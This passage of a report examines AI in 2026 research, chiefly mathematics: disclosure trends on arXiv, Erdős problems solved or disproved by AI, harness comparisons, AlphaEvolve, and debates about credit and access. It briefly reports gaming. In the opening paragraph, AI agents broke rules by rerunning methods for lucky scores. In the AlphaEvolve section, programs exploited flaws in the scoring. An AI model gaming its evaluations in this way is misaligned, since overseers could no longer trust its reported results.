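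The result doesn't extend to everything an expert does. Agents were free to abandon the researcher's idea after a fair trial, and the researchers didn't steer the work once it had begun. People had also decided which faults mattered, chosen the tests and written the rules, and those decisions affected the results. For five of the ten faults, the winning method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points. All five still passed the check on general abilities, which was designed to catch only larger drops. Somebody would have to decide whether a less deceptive model that follows instructions less well is an improvement. The agents also broke the rules with 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

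### Choosing what is worth trying

Most research proposals can't be scored in half an hour, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test had 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points and whose raters felt strongly confident.

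The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is too wide to rank the models, but the gap between them and the researchers is too large to be due to chance.

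The researchers' 77% depends on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. Before any discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Keeping only confident ratings made after a discussion raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a wide gap in ratings raised it to 77%. One expert's first impression of a proposal may therefore be worth little more than a model's, because the experts' advantage was in clear cases that they had discussed.

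A different test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), found that AI has better judgement than experts once results start to come in. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed each experiment, another AI wrote the code, and the model then used the result to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* measured judgement by how much computing each model or expert needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and some problems had as few as two experts. Even so, this is evidence against the view that judgement as a whole will remain a human advantage.

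*TasteVal* fixed its problems in advance, so experts may still be better at choosing which problems to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but were much worse at anticipating their specific approaches.

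Both *IdeaTaste* and *TASTE* use researchers' own choices as the standard, so neither could detect a model whose judgement was better than the researchers'. A model that preferred a neglected but excellent idea would lose marks. To find out whose judgement is better, researchers would have to carry out some of the proposals on which their choices and the models' differ, which would take years for many research questions.

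## Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the hardest test of the claim that the best practitioners will be those who use AI best. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, sometimes with almost no human help, so skill in using it may make little difference. The results are also unusually clear, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, without a panel of judges.

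### Who uses AI for mathematics

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. An OpenAI model searched each paper for statements about how its authors had used AI. The study counted AI's contribution as substantive if it had helped to construct a proof, formulate a problem, check an argument or do similar research work, but not if it had only edited text, written code or found references.

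| Month in 2026 | Papers | Papers disclosing a substantive contribution by AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 73 | 1.39% |
| April | 5,097 | 110 | 2.16% |
| May | 5,525 | 174 | 3.15% |
| June | 6,106 | 253 | 4.14% |
| July | 6,464 | 470 | 7.27% |
| August, to the 20th | 4,487 | 632 | 14.09% |

Some authors use AI without saying so, so the true share was probably higher throughout. Part of the growth may also come from authors becoming more open about their use. In June the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement drafted by 16 researchers, urged mathematicians to disclose the tools they use.

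AI helped construct a proof in 1,225 of these 1,712 papers but helped formulate a problem in only 146. Judging by what authors disclosed, people still chose most of the questions. AI use also varied widely between fields. AI contributed substantively to nearly 12% of papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, compared with about 2% of papers on partial differential equations.

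It is hard to tell from these data whether the users were already strong mathematicians. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 35 of the papers, the University of Science and Technology of China 34, Stanford 33 and Peking University 31. These are leading universities, but they also produce many papers without AI. Jin and colleagues don't compare the counts with each university's total output or measure what the papers' authors had achieved before.

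Of the 2,764 authors, 84% appeared on only one such paper, while about 40 appeared on five or more, including one who appeared on 20. Those 40 could be the start of a small group of exceptional users. But nearly two thirds of the papers date from July and August, so most authors had little time to post a second one.

The number of very productive authors is also growing. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found that arXiv's mathematics listings for January to August rose by 33.5% between 2025 and 2026, about 12% more than expected from the trend in other fields. The share of authors who posted at least five papers in those months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%.

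This would happen even if everyone's output grew by the same proportion, so it does not by itself show amplification. If everybody wrote a quarter more, someone who would have posted four papers would now post five and join the productive group. Nee and colleagues also had no record of which authors used AI.

### Problem 728 and the unit distances

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In January 2026, Problem 728 became the first of these problems that mathematicians accepted as fully solved by AI on its own.

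The problem is to find how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*! × *b*! divides exactly into *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. The notation 4! means 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. The problem is trivial without a further condition, because if *a* equals *n*, the gap equals *b*, the two products are identical, and *b* can be any size.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was solved. On 4 January Kevin Barreto announced a proof from two AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and Harmonic's Aristotle had turned it into a Lean proof. But the website stated the problem vaguely, and people on its forum decided that Barreto's version was only part of what Erdős had meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed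 on. By 6 January Aristotle had produced a proof of that version too.

Barreto chose the problem, ran the systems and asked a good follow-up question, but he supplied none of the mathematical ideas. The problem was minor and known methods solved it, so it is weak evidence about what AI could do with harder ones. It does show that people had to decide what the question was, even in this case.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model solved a much more famous problem by disproving a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946. Put *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs. Erdős believed that the largest possible count grows more slowly than *n*<sup>1.01</sup>, or than *n* raised to any other fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements in which the count grows faster than one of these powers.

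*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematical argument in a single attempt. Bloom thinks people had missed it because finding it required meeting four unlikely conditions: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove what Erdős believed, seeing promise in extending his original construction to more exotic number systems, and knowing the relevant parts of advanced number theory. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one expert in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. This may explain why a persistent machine with very broad knowledge has an advantage over specialists.

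Timothy Gowers, another of the nine authors, would have recommended the result to one of the field's leading journals without hesitation. But he was relieved that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He still expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

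### What AI solves when nobody helps

Announcements like these are poor evidence of how much people contribute. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out the cost and the guidance mathematicians gave.

To avoid these difficulties, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on conjectures chosen in advance and allowed no human help. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his website, picking ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and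 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

GPT-6 Astra then had further attempts, many with larger budgets, and its total rose to five.

| Conjecture | What it concerns | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
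| 548 | Trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. The model disproved it.

A proof found with little human input weakens the claim that the best practitioners will be those who use AI best, because that claim requires an expert with AI to do better than AI alone. The model solved Conjecture 74 on every attempt, for about $160 on average, so anyone with access to it could have obtained the solution, and publishing it would not be a sign of skill.

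If each attempt at Conjecture 548 has a one-in-three chance of success, someone who can afford three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time, and someone who can afford one will succeed 33% of the time. An observer who saw only the results could easily mistake the first person's larger budget for greater skill with AI.

People could contribute more on the other 63 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, between two and five on each, and solved none. The test probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because the model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't test mathematicians working with the model, so it is unclear whether an expert could have helped it solve more.

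### The proofs of October and November

AI companies' own results soon went well beyond these problems. According to the timeline in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, which an internal model had produced from attempts at about 4,000 problems. The company credited them all to "OpenAI" and named no human authors. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

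On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can start out smooth and still break down in finite time.

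Alpöge may look like the best example of skill with AI. In July he presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. In August he and two colleagues, with Claude's help, found twelve long-sought grids of numbers called Hadamard matrices. Later that month an internal version of Claude, working under his direction, answered Heinz Hopf's 1947 question about the six-dimensional sphere. The two November proofs bring the total to five major results in about four months.

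But he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and could use versions that outsiders could not. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of his results with those of other people who used the same models and the same amount of computing. His record could therefore reflect mathematical strength, skill with AI, access, or a mix of these. OpenAI's October manuscripts also show that a company can produce many results without a mathematician directing each one.

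### What skilled users add

Better evidence of skill with AI comes from people who got different results from the same kind of model. Liu and his collaborators write harnesses, which are software that organises a model's work on a proof. One of their systems, Rethlas, uses one agent to write a proof in small steps and a second to referee it without having seen the reasoning behind it. The agents repeat this until the referee finds no errors or gaps. Rethlas also gives the model written instructions based on mathematicians' habits, such as trying a simple example first.

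| Problem | Model without the harness | Model with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A question in combinatorics | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete answer | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, in geometry | GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance: no solution | GPT-6 Astra: proof in 20 hours without human help |
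| The Manin constant conjecture, in number theory | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | GPT-6 Astra: correct proof without human help |

In these cases, people who understood both mathematics and AI got more from a model than an ordinary user would. But the evidence is weak, because Liu and his collaborators chose the examples and their software may have used much more computing. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a different test in which neither a more elaborate agent nor access to a large library of papers improved on a simple agent's results.

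Even if harnesses help as much as the table suggests, their inventors don't keep the advantage for long. Anyone can download these systems, so one group's skill improves everybody's results. Newer models also make parts of the software unnecessary, and Liu's group removed several features from its latest system for this reason. In the last two rows of the table, the software did on its own what the model, guided by an expert, had failed to do or had done only slowly.

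Google DeepMind found a similar pattern with AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites a computer program and keeps the versions that score best. The user must supply a goal, a starting program and a way of scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 expert mathematicians used it in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Several papers have come out of this work.

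Deciding what to ask AlphaEvolve for was much of the work. One test problem was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. DeepMind's own experts learned that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a program to search for an arrangement within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement itself. Users also had to notice when a program had raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

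These are real skills, and people learned them by working with the tool. But DeepMind then built much of what its experts had learned into an assistant that helps new users set up experiments. The study had no beginners and no group working without AlphaEvolve, so it can't show how much the mathematicians' expertise helped.

### From a proof to an explanation

Mathematicians usually want to know why a statement is true as well as whether it is. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that AI is making it possible to prove a theorem without the understanding that people used to need to find the proof. Experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by what they call its "smell". A good argument usually makes clear which steps contain the key ideas and which are routine. AI can write an argument that looks good but contains an elementary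 mistake, so this quick test has become less reliable.

In March, Klowden and Tao thought deep conjectures were still out of reach for AI working entirely by itself. The unit distance result made that judgement out of date within two months, but the problem of understanding proofs remained. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

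*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer check establishes only that a proof is valid for the exact statement written in Lean. The check doesn't establish whether this is the statement mathematicians had in mind, whether the result is new, or how much of the work people did.

Mathematicians simplified, explained and extended the proofs described above. Will Sawin found a simpler version of the model's unit distance argument that relies on one prime number instead of many. Bloom found a more natural way to understand the disproof of Conjecture 1. Tao posted an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample two days after Alpöge presented it. Carl Pomerance, who had years earlier worked on questions close to Problem 728, extended his own method and got a slightly stronger result than the one extracted from the AI's proof.

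Much work remains in extending these results. With the numbers Alon and colleagues used as an illustration, the count of unit distances grows like *n* raised to a power only about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup> above 1. Someone also has to judge which results matter. The Jacobian counterexample works in three or more dimensions, but experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. He also observed in May that AI had achieved its best independent results by working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A human mathematician usually chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

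These activities may protect the value of expertise better than proving theorems does, but AI can help with them too. After Pomerance published his stronger result, Sothanaphan matched it in a conversation with ChatGPT. Liu and his collaborators built a checking system on GPT-6 Astra, and in each of 11 OpenAI preprints it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed.

Pomerance and Sawin could improve the results because they already knew the mathematics. These examples better fit the view that AI complements expertise than the view that the best mathematicians will be those best at using it. They also don't show that a separate skill with AI matters.

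### What makes a good mathematician

Mathematicians disagree about how to respond to AI, partly because they disagree about what their work is for. Michael Freedman, who won a Fields Medal for his work in topology, wants them to use AI as much as they can. In *Mathematicians* (2026), he advises them to let AI teach them everything it can about a problem and then push it until it gets stuck. He says that a problem AI solves by itself wasn't hard enough, and that people should work on the largest problems and look for special cases or variants in which they can make progress.

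Freedman sees a risk in this advice. The cryptographer Adi Shamir once told him that he had stopped working on P versus NP, a central problem in computer science, because he couldn't distinguish working on it from doing nothing. Freedman therefore proposes a shared workspace in which mathematicians give their ideas to AI systems, which pass them on to anyone who could use them. The systems could also score how useful each person's ideas had been, and universities could consider those scores when deciding whom to promote.

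His plan needs problems that AI can't solve but that people can still make visible progress on. That range may be narrow, and it is changing fast. On 14 November he listed the Riemann hypothesis among the intractable problems for people to think about. Alpöge released his proof six days later. A doctoral student who picks a hard problem now has to worry that AI will solve it before she finishes her thesis.

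Etingof and Gerovitch put less weight on solving problems. They want mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture", in which people build careers on being first to prove something. Hiring committees would stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. Mathematicians would interpret AI's results, repair errors in the existing literature and decide which questions deserve attention. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually be better at choosing questions too, but they think society will still need people who understand mathematics and can explain it.

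An oral examination would mostly test what candidates understand without AI. If committees adopted this approach, someone who was very good at getting proofs out of AI but couldn't explain them would not count as a leading mathematician. The profession's rules would protect solo skill, much as chess tournaments do by banning computers. Using AI well could still help people who used it to learn, but working with AI doesn't automatically improve what they can do without it. Junior patent lawyers who had worked with an AI tool for three months were on average no better than their peers at reviewing a patent unaided.

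Several other mathematicians have reached similar conclusions. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, imagines a professor who fills a CV with solutions to famous problems by pushing some buttons, without understanding them deeply. The speakers conclude that departments should judge people by what they contribute to human understanding, which can include explaining mathematics that AI created. In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) expects papers to become mainly a way to help people understand mathematics, while a machine keeps track of what AI and people have proved. Liu ranks people who understand and explain an AI-assisted proof above those who use AI tools to find it, and ranks those who build the tools far below both.

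On this view, a skilled AI user would be valuable, but less valuable than a good interpreter. The view is about what the profession should reward, and universities may not follow it. They have long compared candidates by their papers because papers are easy to count, and a committee can't hold a long oral examination with hundreds of applicants.

Young mathematicians have the most to lose while the rules are unclear. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff collected their opinions in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). One respondent asked how hiring committees would know he or she was smart if AI could reproduce the papers. Another worried about how mathematics would remain meritocratic. A third said the atmosphere was tense and people were sometimes openly hostile to mathematicians who didn't embrace AI.

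### Those who decline to use it

Some mathematicians reject AI altogether. Weinreich makes their case in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He argues that mathematicians care less about having solutions than about solving problems, just as athletes aim to play well and not only to win. Writing a proof also builds the understanding mathematicians need for later ideas. If AI does the solving and the writing, it removes the activity that made the subject worth pursuing. More papers would not make up for this, because mathematicians were already producing results faster than anyone could absorb them.

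Proofs by AI can't refute an argument about what mathematics is for, just as a runner doesn't give up running because cars are faster. The argument is harder to apply to jobs and grants, because people who pay for research may want the results more than the activity. Researchers could test Weinreich's factual claim about writing, which fits the trials in which people learned less when they let AI do the work. But those trials lasted hours or months, and a mathematician's training takes years.

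Etingof and Gerovitch expect that nobody will be able to opt out of the changes in the profession, but they ask colleagues to respect those who choose not to use AI. Liu goes further and wants the profession to protect them, because it may need people who rely on their own creativity. A mixture of methods would also help if AI leads most mathematicians towards the same ideas, since those who work without it may find others.

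### Who can afford the best tools

Skill in using AI is little help to someone without access to the best models. One attempt on all 68 conjectures cost Adamczewski and Bloom roughly $20,000, and reaching five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing. Companies and rich universities can pay that much, but most doctoral students can't. The strongest models may not even be for sale, since OpenAI and Anthropic produced several of the year's most important results with systems they hadn't released.

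The use of AI in mathematics is already concentrated. Jin and colleagues estimate that the United States and China each account for about a third of authors on papers with a substantive contribution from AI. The United Kingdom is next, with 7.7%. The United States and China have many mathematicians, so these shares don't prove that mathematicians elsewhere lack access. OpenAI's models appear in 60% of papers that disclosed any use of AI, and Anthropic's in 22%, which leaves much of the field dependent on two companies.

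The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that universities and funders may begin to reward the use of AI for its own sake. That would disadvantage researchers who have no access to the tools or are unwilling to use products from companies whose values they don't share. It could also push researchers towards problems that suit AI and away from those that experts consider important. If AI use were rewarded in this way, the people who use it best would advance because of how the profession distributes money and jobs, whether or not they did better mathematics.

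The working group behind the declaration recommends public computing facilities and university laboratories that don't depend on industry. It also wants credit and responsibility to stay with human authors, a principle OpenAI did not follow in its October manuscripts. *Hostages* (2026) proposes that mathematics departments install their own language models and train them on local information. Such models would give more people access but would probably be weaker than the companies' best systems. The declaration accepts this kind of drawback, since it calls on mathematicians to consider whether their values are worth a delay in getting results.

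### Comparing mathematicians with and without AI

None of these studies compares strong and weak mathematicians with and without AI, so they can't show whether AI narrows or widens the gap between them. The arXiv data cover users but not their earlier ability, the Erdős test had no human participants, and the AlphaEvolve study included only experts.

A project called First Proof has produced material that would suit such a comparison. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but whose solutions they haven't published. Everyone therefore knows that a solution exists, and AI can't have read it. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees accepted at least one solution for seven of the problems.

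Researchers could give new problems of this kind to doctoral students and established mathematicians in the relevant field, and randomly assign which problems each person attempts with AI. The same model would attempt every problem alone, with the same budget. If the established mathematicians solved problems with AI that neither the students with AI nor the model alone could solve, expertise would still matter for proving theorems. If some people repeatedly did better with AI than their results without it predicted, that would be evidence that using AI is a separate skill.

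Such a trial would test problem-solving, which is the part of mathematics where AI is already strongest. To test whether people choose better questions, researchers would have to let them pick their own problems and wait to see which results other mathematicians use.
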